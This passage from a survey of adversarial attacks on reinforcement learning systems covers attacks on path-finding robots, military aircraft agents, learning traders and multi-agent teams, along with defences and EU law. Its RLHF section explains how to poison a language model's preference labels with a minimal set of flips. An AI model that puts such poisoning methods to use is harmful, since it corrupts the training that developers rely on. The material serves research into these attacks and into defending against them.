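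Smoothing can also provide a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a robot chose its move by a vote over many noisy copies of its observation. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning move gets a share $p$ of the votes, no change to the observation smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is about 0.13.

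This guarantee is too small to cover the attacks in the table. $R$ limits the combined size of all the changes, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. An attack that shifts all 75 values by 0.2 has a combined size of $0.2\sqrt{75}$, or about 1.7, while the average $R$ after the combined training was 0.14. The robots in the table also do not vote, and when Ahmed made them vote, their success fell to about 65% without any attack.

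Ahmed argues that one misled robot can block its neighbours until the whole team jams. That is plausible, but the attacker altered all four robots' observations at once, so the results do not show which robots made mistakes and which got stuck behind them. Sharing one policy adds another risk, because a false reading that fools one robot will fool any other in the same situation. Ahmed counted arrivals but not collisions, and did not test larger teams or maps. An attacker who controls one robot would not need false readings, because they could mislead the others through that robot's movements.

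### Aircraft that have flown under learned policies

The clearest public evidence that reinforcement learning has been used to control large machines comes from military aircraft. The American drone maker GA-ASI (2023) reports that it flew its Avenger jet drone with three reinforcement learning systems in December 2022. One used several agents to steer the real Avenger and a simulated one as they chased a target together. In a separate flight, GA-ASI sent an operator's commands over a satellite link to AI pilots that run reinforcement learning algorithms.

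Shield AI, an American defence company, told DefenseScoop (2024) that it had put a reinforcement learning agent on the X-62A, a modified F-16, for a dogfight demonstration with US Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall aboard. The agent was developed from the winner of a simulated dogfighting contest in 2020. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* also attributes the company's work on the aircraft to extensive reinforcement learning. According to Edwards Air Force Base, safety pilots on the X-62A could disengage the AI but never had to during its dogfights there.

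Helsing (2025), a German defence company, reports that its agent Centaur, trained by self-play, flew a Saab Gripen E over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025. Centaur manoeuvred against a second Gripen flown by a human pilot, at distances too great for the pilots to see each other, and signalled to the safety pilot in its own aircraft when to fire. The safety pilot could take back control at any time.

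Four later announcements are less specific about training and do not mention reinforcement learning, though any of the systems they describe could use it. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, described flights in which an AI agent controlled a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit. The pilot can switch the agent off, and DARPA plans to test several agents in flight together. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts by the X-62A over eight flights. GA-ASI (2026) used government autonomy software to intercept a human-piloted aircraft. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* describes agents that Saab trained over millions of simulated flight hours and then flew on the Gripen E.

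All of these flights were tests or demonstrations. Only GA-ASI's 2022 flight clearly combined reinforcement learning with more than one agent, and one of its two aircraft was simulated.

An agent's observations are probably the easiest thing for an enemy to influence. In Lockheed Martin's flights, an infrared sensor tracked the target and the agent used the sensor's data to steer. An enemy could try to mislead such an agent with a decoy, without breaking into the aircraft's systems. GA-ASI planned to retrain its agents on data from its flight, so a successful deception could also affect later versions.

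Self-play may also have left Centaur with blind spots like KataGo's, so an enemy pilot could look for manoeuvres that it handles badly. But to practise against Centaur as the Go attackers did against KataGo, the enemy would have to steal Centaur's software or build a close imitation of it.

Such practical obstacles can rule out an attack that works in a laboratory. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examined attacks that hide objects from the US military's AI. It found many of them infeasible to design and deploy, because the attacker would need too much knowledge or an impractical means of attack. An enemy can also use established techniques that do not target the AI. The study covers object detection, not flying, but an attacker who wanted to compute exact sensor errors for a fighter agent would have the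 same difficulty getting the necessary knowledge and a practical means of attack.

### What an attack on military AI could lead to

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), which the British Foreign Office commissioned, considers how attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure could affect relations between states. It is not specific to reinforcement learning. RAND worked through five scenarios, so its findings are judgements about possible consequences, not measurements.

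It can be hard to tell an attack from a malfunction. If several drones patrolling near a border suddenly turn back, an enemy may have altered their observations, or their policy may have met conditions it cannot handle. A commander who misjudges the cause could retaliate for a software fault or leave an attacker free to continue. RAND adds that non-state groups can also acquire these techniques, which makes it even harder to establish who was responsible.

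RAND finds that, even without an attack, a country's defence loses credibility with rivals and allies if they believe its AI is easy to fool. It also warns that attacks on AI may shift the balance towards the side that strikes first, and that an attack could accidentally reach nuclear forces that share command and communication systems with conventional ones.

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* treats this less as a new kind of danger. It argues that military AI has much the same vulnerabilities as other computer systems, and that the offensive use of AI does not by itself make nuclear war more or less likely, because states will respond to the damage and casualties whether or not AI was involved. But it agrees with RAND that AI leaves more room for misjudgement, because AI systems act quickly and for reasons people cannot easily see.

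This makes the response to an incident as important as the strength of the policy. RAND recommends fallback systems, reviews after serious incidents, and communication channels with rivals. Better training, such as Ahmed's, might prevent some failures, but it would not help a commander find out what caused the rest.

### Moving the price that a trader learns from

A learning trader's reward usually comes from its profit. If it holds $q_t$ shares while the price moves from $p_t$ to $p_{t+1}$, and pays trading costs $c_t$, a simple version is

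$$r_t = q_t\,(p_{t+1} - p_t) - c_t$$

Everyone who trades a stock helps set its price. If the learner holds 1,000 shares at \$10.00 and another trader buys enough shares to push the price to \$10.05, the learner's reward rises by \$50, although nothing about the company has changed.

Strictly speaking, this is a change to the environment and not reward poisoning, because the learner receives the reward exactly as the market produced it, but the effect on learning can be the same. Securing the price feed would not help, since the feed is accurate. The attacker needs only an ordinary trading account.

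An attacker could use this to teach the learner to make losing trades. For example, buying 1,000 shares after a burst of small orders might lose an average of \$20. If the learner has done so 30 times, it has lost \$600 in total. The attacker then creates such bursts and, whenever the learner buys, pushes the price up by five cents before the learner receives its reward. This adds \$50 to each trade, turning the usual \$20 loss into a \$30 gain. After 21 of these trades, the learner's total is \$30, so buying looks profitable.

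The attack has two weaknesses. A learner that expects a loss will rarely buy, so the attacker may have to wait a long time for 21 experimental purchases. An online learner would also soon correct the mistake, because two ordinary losses of \$20 would make the average negative again. To keep the learner buying, the attacker would have to keep paying, like the attacker in the single-learner example who raised the reward of the target action.

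The attacker would benefit more if the firm stopped training after the 21st false success, because the frozen policy would keep buying after every burst and the attacker could sell to it each time. Manipulation still costs money, since the attacker buys at rising prices and may have to sell for less. If each push cost \$40, the 21 pushes would cost \$840, and the attacker would need 42 sales at a profit of \$20 each to recover its money. The firm might retrain the policy before that.

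An attacker who pushes up a share price can have a larger effect when several learners hold the share. If ten learners each hold 1,000 shares, a five-cent rise adds \$50 to each learner's reward, and the attacker pays for the rise only once. Any learner that buys in response pushes the price up further, much as the voltage controllers in Veith and colleagues' simulation added to the attacker's disturbance.

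Automated trading programs have already amplified each other's mistakes without an attacker. CNAS's *How Adversarial Attacks Could Destabilize Military AI Systems* (2020) notes that runaway interactions between such programs caused a series of flash crashes, and that markets introduced rules to limit the effects. Those programs may not have learned from rewards. A rule that pauses trading after a sudden large fall would do little against an attacker who moves a price by 0.5%, although manipulating prices is illegal in most major markets.

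The dollar amounts in this example are invented. The evidence that learning traders are exposed to attack is weaker than the evidence for path-finding robots, because it comes from reasoning about how prices form, not from a measured attack. Trading firms seldom publish their methods, so it is hard to know how many live systems learn from rewards or how often their owners freeze them.

### Human preferences as a training signal

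Developers of language models usually cannot write a formula that scores a good answer, so they ask people. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. A common version assumes that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $a'$ with probability

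$$P(a \succ a') = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(a')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. If the two rewards are 2 and 1, the first answer wins about 73% of the time. The language model then learns by reinforcement to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

When a language model is trained with a reward model, people's labels take the place of the environment's reward. If someone reverses a label, the reward model learns to give the worse answer a higher score, and the language model learns from that score. A false label is therefore a form of reward poisoning. An attacker might alter the stored labels, but a labeler could also enter false ones without breaking into anything.

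Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* presents an attack on this method. The attacker can reverse existing labels but cannot add comparisons or change answers. It tries to make training produce a particular target policy with as few reversals as possible.

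The analysis covers log-linear policies, which score each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $\theta_{\mu}$ the weights of the model before this training, and $\Delta\psi$ the difference between the features of the two answers. The label $o$ is 1 if the person preferred the first answer and −1 if not. The training loss for one comparison is

$$\ell(\theta) = -\log\sigma(o z), \qquad z = \beta\,\Delta\psi^{\top}(\theta - \theta_{\mu})$$

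where $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets. Training follows the gradient of this loss, which shows how to change the weights. With the true label, the gradient is $-o\beta\Delta\psi\,\sigma(-oz)$. With the reversed label, it is $o\beta\Delta\psi\,\sigma(oz)$. Because $\sigma(oz)$ and $\sigma(-oz)$ always add up to 1, the difference is

$$o\beta\,\Delta\psi$$

The weights $\theta$ have dropped out, so the attacker can calculate the effect of each reversal in advance, without knowing how training will proceed.

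Training ends when the gradients of all comparisons, together with a penalty for moving far from $\theta_{\mu}$, add up to zero. The attacker calculates this sum for the target policy with the true labels and calls it $g^{\dagger}$. It then looks for a set of labels $\mathcal{F}$ whose reversal cancels it:

$$\sum_{i \in \mathcal{F}} o_i\,\beta\,\Delta\psi_i = -g^{\dagger}$$

Reversing one label shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, so the attacker must reverse at least $\|g^{\dagger}\|/(2\beta)$ labels. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and $g^{\dagger}$ has a length of 1.4, the attacker must reverse at least seven.

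Finding the smallest set is hard in general, because the number of possible sets doubles with every label. The paper offers two methods. One searches for the fewest reversals with techniques from the mathematics of lattices, and is practical only for small datasets. The other is faster and works towards a fixed limit on reversals:

1. Start with the total shift that the attack needs, $-g^{\dagger}$.
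2. Choose the unused label whose effect correlates most strongly with the shift, after adjusting for the size of the effect.
3. Reverse that label and subtract its effect from the shift.
4. Repeat until the remainder is small enough or the attacker reaches its limit.

Both methods found the same seven labels to reverse among 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. Training on the altered labels produced a policy 0.224 away from the one trained on the true labels and 0.012 away from the target. Distance here is the sum of the absolute differences in the answers' probabilities. The fast method took about a seventh of a millisecond, and the lattice method took 0.7 seconds.

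The test favoured the attacker because the experiment defined its target by reversing seven labels, which guaranteed that a solution existed. An attacker who wanted a chatbot to recommend a particular product might find that no set of reversals comes close. Seven labels are also 14% of the dataset, and a distance of 0.224 does not show whether the answers became harmful.

The variety of the comparisons affects what the attacker can achieve. Let $B$ be the size of the largest effect of any one reversal, and $\mu$ the greatest similarity in direction between any two effects, from 0 to 1. The paper proves that $K$ reversals cannot cancel $g^{\dagger}$ exactly if

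$$\|g^{\dagger}\|^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big)$$

With $B = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$, seven reversals cannot cancel a gradient longer than about 3.9. If two of the effects point in the same direction, $\mu$ is 1 and the limit rises to 7. A dataset with many near-identical comparisons therefore gives a weaker guarantee.

An attack on a full language model is harder to calculate because the model's features change as it learns. The effect of reversing a label therefore depends on the current weights, and the attacker cannot work out every effect in advance. An attacker might still do damage with an approximate calculation or without aiming at an exact policy.

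The attack also involves only one learner. If developers trained several language models together, a poisoned model could pass its errors to the others. For example, if one model judged another's answers, a judge trained on false labels would give false rewards, even if nobody had tampered with the other model's data. The DPO calculation does not cover this case because it assumes that the set of comparisons stays fixed during training.

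## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The attack on preference labels works because training assumes every label is correct, and the low-effort attacks on rewards exploit the same assumption about rewards. Developers can design a learner to allow for some tampering, but it then learns more slowly. They can also train agents against simulated attackers, calculate guarantees that hold for small changes, or protect the equipment around the learner. Each of these defences helps against some attacks, but most of them reduce performance, require more data or cost money even if no one attacks.

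### Learners that allow for false rewards

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, study a learner that repeatedly chooses among $K$ actions. The attacker sees each choice and its true reward, then decides what reward to report. The learner assumes that these changes add up to at most $C$ over $T$ rounds. It tries all remaining actions equally often and drops an action once its average trails the best average by more than

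$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{C}{N}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of times it has tried each action and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The square root allows for ordinary luck, and $C/N$ is the furthest that an attacker with budget $C$ can move an average of $N$ rewards. The learner's regret, measured in true rewards, is then at most of the order of

$$\sum_{k \neq k^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_k} + KC$$

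where $k^*$ is the best action and $\Delta_k$ is the gap between its average reward and that of action $k$.

In the earlier single-learner example, the good action pays 0.8 and the attacker's target pays 0.3, over 1,000,000 rounds. With $\delta = 0.01$, the rule gives roughly these results:

| Tampering the learner allows for | Regret without an attack | Regret under attack |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 160 | 499,600, after changes totalling 705 |
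| **6,000** | 13,500 | At most 20,000, after changes totalling 6,000 |

The trusting learner drops the bad action after about 320 trials. But if an attacker reports 0 for the good action 881 times in a row, the learner permanently drops that one instead. The cautious learner needs about 27,000 trials of each action before it decides, even without an attack. Its guarantee no longer holds if the attacker's changes exceed 6,000, so its protection also depends on a good estimate of the attacker's budget.

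Wang and colleagues show that a better algorithm cannot avoid this trade-off. If a learner has regret $R_T$ without an attack, some attack with total changes of the same order as $R_T$ makes its regret grow in proportion to time. A small attack is therefore enough against a learner that loses little in normal use.

The same limit applies to a learner that isn't given the budget $C$. Wang and colleagues prove a regret bound of about $\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$ for one such method, ignoring logarithms. With two actions and 1,000,000 rounds, the first term is about 1,400. The second reaches 1,000,000 when $C$ is about 700, and the bound then guarantees nothing. They also prove that a learner with regret of the form $T^{\alpha} + C^{\beta}$, with $\alpha$ between 1/2 and 1, must have $\beta \ge 1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 3/4$, the guarantee could last until $C$ is around 32,000, but the bound on regret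 without an attack would also be around 32,000.

### Two ways to count tampering

Some older theorems seem to contradict this. They show that some learners' regret is at most a slowly growing term plus the total corruption, so an attacker would need a budget proportional to $T$ to cause regret proportional to $T$. The attacks on single learners described earlier needed far smaller budgets.

The theorems count tampering differently. Let $X_{k,t}$ be the true reward that action $k$ would bring in round $t$, $\tilde{X}_{k,t}$ the altered one, and $I_t$ the action that the learner chooses. The two totals are

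$$C' = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_k\left|X_{k,t} - \tilde{X}_{k,t}\right| \qquad C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|X_{I_t,t} - \tilde{X}_{I_t,t}\right|$$

Attack cost corresponds to $C$, which includes only the reward changes that occur. The older theorems use $C'$, which also includes changes to rewards that the learner never receives.

If the attacker cuts the good action's reward from 0.8 to 0.2, and the learner chooses that action 10,000 times in 1,000,000 rounds, the attack cost is 6,000. An attacker who had to set all rewards before seeing the learner's choice would have to alter the good action's reward in every round, so $C'$ would be 600,000. The learner can lose at most 500,000, so a regret bound that includes 600,000 allows any possible loss, and the attack can succeed without contradicting the theorem.

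If the attacker must commit to its reward changes before seeing the learner's action, the learner can protect itself by choosing at random, so that the attacker wastes some changes on actions the learner does not take. Random choice loses this advantage against an attacker who sees the action before changing the reward. Operators therefore need to know which kind of attacker a guarantee covers, since someone who intercepts rewards on a data link can probably see the actions too.

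*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses the stricter count, $C$, for problems in which actions share features. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) covers sequences of decisions, where the attacker can change the environment as well as the reward. The attacker knows the learner's policy but must decide before each episode whether to corrupt it, and $C$ is the number of corrupted episodes. Regret could be as high as $C\sqrt{T} + C^2$. For 500 corrupted episodes and $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, the first term alone is 500,000. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) removes the $\sqrt{T}$ multiplier, so corruption adds a separate term to the regret.

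### Several learners with corrupted data

When several agents learn, a defence has to lead them to an equilibrium despite the false data. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) proves that players who use mirror descent, a standard rule for gradually improving a policy, still approach the set of Nash equilibria if their total departure from the rule is finite. This result applies more directly to faulty or disobedient players than to false rewards. It would not cover an attacker whose total interference grows with $\sqrt{T}$, because that total has no limit.

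More is known about stored records. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, let an attacker replace a share $\epsilon$ of the records with anything it likes. The learner has to find policies $\pi$ and $\nu$ for two opponents. The measure of failure is

$$V^{*,\nu}(s) - V^{\pi,*}(s)$$

where $*$ marks a best response. This is the total that the two players could gain by deviating alone, so it is 0 in a Nash equilibrium.

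No method can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of $Hd\epsilon$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $d$ is the number of features that describe the game, and $\epsilon$ is the share of false records. This limit does not depend on the number of records, so more data with the same share of false records would not lower it. One of the paper's methods comes within a factor of about $H$ of the limit if the corrupted data still cover every direction in the feature space.

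If the clean data had enough coverage but the corrupted data does not, the general guarantee depends on $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Reducing the false records from 1% to 0.01% then shrinks the corruption term by a factor of 10 instead of 100. Without full coverage, the learner also has to know $\epsilon$, because otherwise it cannot be guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium.

The coverage requirement is stricter with two players than with one. A single learner needs records of a good policy, while two opponents need records of an equilibrium and of what happens when either one departs from it. A log in which two traffic signals always favour the main road would not be enough, because it does not show the reward East gets for choosing the side street while West stays on the main road.

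*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to $n$ agents that learn from preference labels. The method first estimates each agent's rewards with a technique that tolerates false records. It then calculates a high and a low estimate of each policy's value and picks the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap. The guaranteed gap again grows almost in proportion to $\epsilon$ under full coverage and as $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ under weaker coverage. It also grows in proportion to $n$, partly because it adds up what every agent could gain.

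The main drawback is computing time. The version for full coverage evaluates every joint policy, and two agents with two actions each, ten states and ten steps already have $2^{200}$ deterministic joint policies. To get a faster method, Nika and colleagues settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which may require the agents to share a random signal.

These guarantees apply to records that an attacker has already altered. If an attacker overrides actions during learning, as in Liu and Lai's mixed attack, a tolerant learner would help only by forcing the attacker to keep intervening.

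### Training against simulated attackers

Adversarial training requires no estimate of the attacker's budget. The developer attacks the agents in simulation and lets them learn from the experience. Lee and colleagues turned their interaction-breaking attack into a training method called IBAL:

1. At the start of each episode, split the team at random into two groups, the smaller with at most half of the agents.
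2. Hide the groups from each other and, with some probability, replace the smaller group's actions with those that have the least connection to what the other group does.
3. Raise the maximum probability by 10% whenever the team succeeds in at least 80% of episodes.

The experiments compared IBAL with eight other training methods on six StarCraft II maps. The table gives win rates on a map where eight identical soldiers fight eight others. In the sensor-error attack, the attacker calculates a small, harmful change to one agent's observation.

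| Training | No attack | Sensor errors | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One teammate missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | 92.8% | 75.7% | 14.6% | 7.3% | 13.3% |
| **Against sensor errors** | 98.0% | 96.5% | 41.7% | 10.4% | 21.9% |
| **Against Wolfpack** | 96.5% | 92.7% | 85.5% | 13.5% | 25.4% |
| **IBAL** | 99.3% | 95.6% | 79.0% | 88.4% | 87.0% |

Each method does well against the attack it was trained on. The teams trained against sensor errors or Wolfpack did little better than a normal team when their agents could not see or influence one another. IBAL generalised much better to other attacks, but the Wolfpack-trained team still beat it under the Wolfpack attack on four of the six maps. The test with a missing teammate is the most useful one for an operator, because it represents an ordinary breakdown and none of the methods trained on it directly, although IBAL's training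 with hidden teammates was similar.

In this example, adversarial training did not reduce performance when there was no attack. It required more computing and more settings to choose, including the maximum size of the smaller group. If that group is too large, the attack becomes so severe that the team cannot learn.

Protection was weaker when the game was less predictable. In a version of StarCraft II with random teams and starting positions, IBAL won between 52% and 78% of games without an attack. Under the interaction-breaking attack, it won between 33% and 50%, compared with between 22% and 27% for the best of the other methods. Lee and colleagues used new random seeds for the test attacks, but familiar attack methods. The Go experiments were a harsher test because the researchers let a new attacker search for remaining weaknesses.

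### Whether protection carries over

Li and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with 34 variations of the training settings and 13 disturbances. Performance under false observations was a poor guide to performance under disturbed actions or a changed environment. Results for small disturbances to all agents were also a poor guide to results for a large disturbance to one agent. Developers therefore have to test each kind of disturbance separately.

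Policies that did well in normal conditions also tended to withstand mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew more severe. Ordinary good training may therefore be enough against small faults, but deliberate attacks need a dedicated defence.

The choice of training settings can matter as much as the defence. Giving every agent a copy of the same policy often made teams less robust, although it helped when the agents had identical roles. Li and colleagues also applied their best settings to ERNIE, an existing defence that discourages a policy from changing its actions much when an observation changes slightly. This improved ERNIE's performance under disturbance by 66% on average. A comparison that leaves one method on its default settings may therefore reflect the settings more than the defence. Finding good settings takes a lot of computation, though, and the whole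 study used about 230,000 GPU hours.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found similar limits in single-agent tasks. It compared 14 robust methods with six standard ones under 220 disturbances. The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard methods under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points higher under the strongest, on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task.

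A method's stated purpose did not reliably predict its strengths. One method trained against false observations did best of all the online methods under both false observations and disturbed actions. Combined disturbances were harder to withstand than single ones, and under them the strongest online and offline methods both fell below half of their normal scores. A real attacker might well combine disturbances, for example by delaying a robot's commands while distorting its camera image.

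### Guarantees against false readings

Tests show only how a policy handles the attacks the testers tried. A certificate, such as the voting guarantee described earlier for path-finding robots, is a mathematical guarantee that covers every change up to a given size.

That guarantee covers one decision by one robot. If four robots each make 64 decisions in an episode, they make 256 together. If the guarantee covers 99% of decisions, and the gaps occur independently, it covers all 256 in only about 8% of episodes. One unprotected decision can send a robot into a corridor that another needs, and the later guarantees then apply to a situation the attacker has made worse. A limit on the total harm in an episode would avoid this problem, but such limits can be too loose to use, as with the MinMax attack.

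Even when the attacker can make only limited changes to observations, the best policy may be unclear. Suppose West's main road is busier 70% of the time and its side street 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 for giving the green light to the busier road and 0 otherwise. An attacker can make either situation look like the other.

| West's policy | Without an attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
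| **Trust the detectors** | 1 | 0 |
| **Always main road** | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Always side street** | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Under attack, "always main road" is the best policy when the main road is busier, and "always side street" is best when it is not. West cannot tell which situation it is in, so no policy is best in both. Han, Su and colleagues (2022) prove in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* that when an attacker alters observations, neither a policy that is best in every state nor a robust version of Nash equilibrium is guaranteed to exist. They instead look for policies with the best worst-case average over the starting states, and prove that these exist if there are finitely many states and actions. In the example, such a policy always gives green to the main road, which loses 0.3 per decision when nobody attacks.

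### Teammates that may be traitors

An agent can also protect itself by learning which teammates to trust. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023), Li, Guo, Xiu and colleagues treat each teammate as either loyal or hostile. Each agent starts with an estimate of how likely a teammate is to be hostile, updates that estimate from what it observes, and chooses its actions accordingly.

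Suppose West thinks there is a 10% chance that East is hostile. A loyal signal makes an odd choice 5% of the time and a hostile one 50% of the time. After one odd choice, the probability that East is hostile is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.53$$

After a second, it is about 0.92, and West can stop relying on East's cooperation. But a traitor can avoid suspicion by behaving normally until an attack is worthwhile. In Li and colleagues' large study, EIR-MAPPO, a method of this kind, also remained vulnerable to false observations.

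Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, prove that no learner can fully solve the problem of a compromised member that waits before attacking. In their setting, a central learner plans the actions of a whole team, but some unknown members may replace their actions after seeing the plan. The learner observes the states and rewards, but not the actions the team took. It seeks the plan with the best guaranteed reward against the worst behaviour of the compromised members.

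For example, a team might choose between plans A and B, which each earn 0.5 per episode if everyone cooperates. In one possible world, a traitor can reduce the reward to 0 only under plan A, and in the other, only under plan B. If the traitor behaves loyally for 1,000 episodes, the learner receives 0.5 every time in both worlds, so it cannot tell which plan is vulnerable. It must use one of the plans at least 500 times, and in one of the worlds that plan is the vulnerable one. In that world, the team has lost nothing so far, but its exposure, the total reward the traitor could have destroyed, is at least 250.

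Sun and Wang call this exposure security regret. It equals the regret against the attack that happened plus the gap between that attack and the worst possible one. Their learner keeps the first part to about $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ over $K$ episodes, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. If the traitors always carry out the worst possible attack, the second part is zero and the team learns a secure plan without identifying them. If they hold back, the second part can grow in proportion to time. An operator therefore cannot treat a long record without incidents as evidence that the team is secure, and needs tests that make team members misbehave.

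The guarantee also gets weaker in larger teams, because $\sqrt{A}$ grows from 2 for two signals with two choices each to 32 for ten such signals. The proof assumes that the learner can solve a difficult optimisation problem in every episode, and it covers teams with a central planner but not agents that decide separately.

### Protecting the system around the learner

Operators can prevent some attacks without changing the learning algorithm. To authenticate a reward or command, the sender attaches a code calculated from the message and a secret key. If an attacker changes 0.8 to 0.1 on the way, the code no longer matches, and a message counter stops the attacker from resending an old message. This protects the data link but does not help if the sender lies or if the attacker changes the real environment, as with the trader who moves a share price.

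Redundant sensors help protect a controller against false readings. If three detectors report 12, 11 and 3 waiting cars, a controller that uses the middle value acts on 11. With $2f + 1$ sensors, the middle value always stays within the range of the genuine readings as long as no more than $f$ are false. A system therefore needs three sensors to tolerate one false reading and five to tolerate two. The sensors should also work in different ways, because an attack that works on one camera will probably work on others of the same model.

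Limits on actions contain the damage from a misled policy, but they can interfere with learning. If a safety filter replaces a dangerous command with a safe one without reporting the change to the learner, the learner credits the safe result to the dangerous command, as it would under action poisoning. The filter should report the action that was actually taken so that the learner can record it.

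Freezing the policy stops false rewards from changing it, but also stops it from adapting. If a new school changes traffic patterns, for instance, a frozen policy may handle them badly. Operators can compromise by retraining a copy on newly collected experience and testing it before they install it. An attacker can still poison the stored experience, but the operator gets a chance to notice and can return to the earlier version.

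Monitoring should measure safety separately from reward, since an attack such as MinMax can make a system less safe without lowering its reward. Chen and colleagues show that, even without an attacker, policies that perform a task equally well can differ in safety. Two policies for a robot arm that opens a drawer both had task scores of 99.6%, but one stayed within its safety-cost limit in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

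A monitor also produces false alarms. If a city monitors 1,000 signals and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per hour, staff receive about 24 false alarms a day. Switching to a simple backup controller after every alarm can delay traffic more than an attack does. At the simulated Cologne junction, the fixed timing plan caused longer waits than 20 false cars per lane did. An attacker who could trigger the alarm at will would do more damage by forcing a switch to such a backup than by adding the false cars, so operators need a backup that performs well.

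### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these measures a legal duty. High-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. That wording fits poisoned records and observation attacks better than it fits a hostile driver or trader, because every input the driver or trader causes may be accurate. However, the article also has a broader rule against unauthorised people exploiting a system's vulnerabilities.

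The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and in the supply of electricity. The 2024 text defines a safety component to include any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover a learned controller for signals or voltage. But the Act's introductory notes describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it without being necessary for it to function. A signal controller may not fit that description, because a junction needs one to work normally. The case for excluding a tool is stronger if it only proposes signal timings or line switching to staff. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and driving software in cars comes mainly under separate vehicle-approval rules.

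These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including traffic and electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Under the 2024 text, a system already in use when the duties begin generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. A city that installs a learned signal controller before December 2027 could therefore run it for more than two years before Article 15 applies.

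## Which domains would be most exposed to a realistic attacker?

An attacker who can overwrite every agent's actions already controls the system, so teaching the agents a bad policy may seem pointless. For example, someone who can set every traffic signal in a city can jam the roads immediately. This objection applies to Liu and Lai's mixed attack and to any other attack that requires control of every agent's actions.

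### Why mislead agents that you can already override?

One reason is that the attacker has to interfere less and less. Take the game in which two agents earn 1 each by cooperating and 0.1 each by defecting, and the attacker wants both to defect. If the agents had learned to cooperate, an attacker who only overrode them would have to change all 20,000 of their actions in every 10,000 rounds. Under the mixed attack, if each agent's regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{T}$, the expected number of changed actions is at most

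$$\frac{2\sqrt{T}}{0.1} = 20\sqrt{T}$$

This limit allows up to 2,000 changes in the first 10,000 rounds. If the attack followed the limit exactly, it would make only about 100 changes in the 10,000 rounds after the millionth. An operator might mistake those for equipment faults. The false rewards are also hard to notice, because the attacker reports 0, which is within the normal range. Liu and Lai point out that values far outside that range would be easy to detect.

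The tampering is hardest to hide at the start, because half of the changes on this curve come in the first quarter of the run. The damage is visible throughout, and a city would notice jammed roads even if it missed the tampering. But an engineer checking the logs would find the agents choosing the bad actions themselves, and might blame the training.

A learned fault can also outlast the attacker's access. If a developer trains a policy for a month, freezes it and copies it to 1,000 robots, an attacker with access only to the training computers can plant a fault in all of them. Overriding the robots in use would require access to each one, or to a system that commands them all.

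In experiments on the video games Breakout and Pong, attacks during training did lasting damage only when they were frequent. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017), an attacker altered the learner's observations with a fixed probability at each training step. Policies trained with a probability of 80% or 100% still performed badly in tests without an attack, while those trained at 20% or 40% did almost as well as policies trained normally.

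### When the attacker leaves

An online learner may recover once the false data stop. In the earlier example, 51 false rewards pushed West's average for the main road just below 0.3, its estimate for the side street. A single true reward of 0.8 would bring the average back above 0.3. If West picks a random action in 5% of its steps, it tries the main road about once every 40 steps, so it would soon recover. After 1,000 false rewards, it would need 381 true ones, which would take about 15,000 steps.

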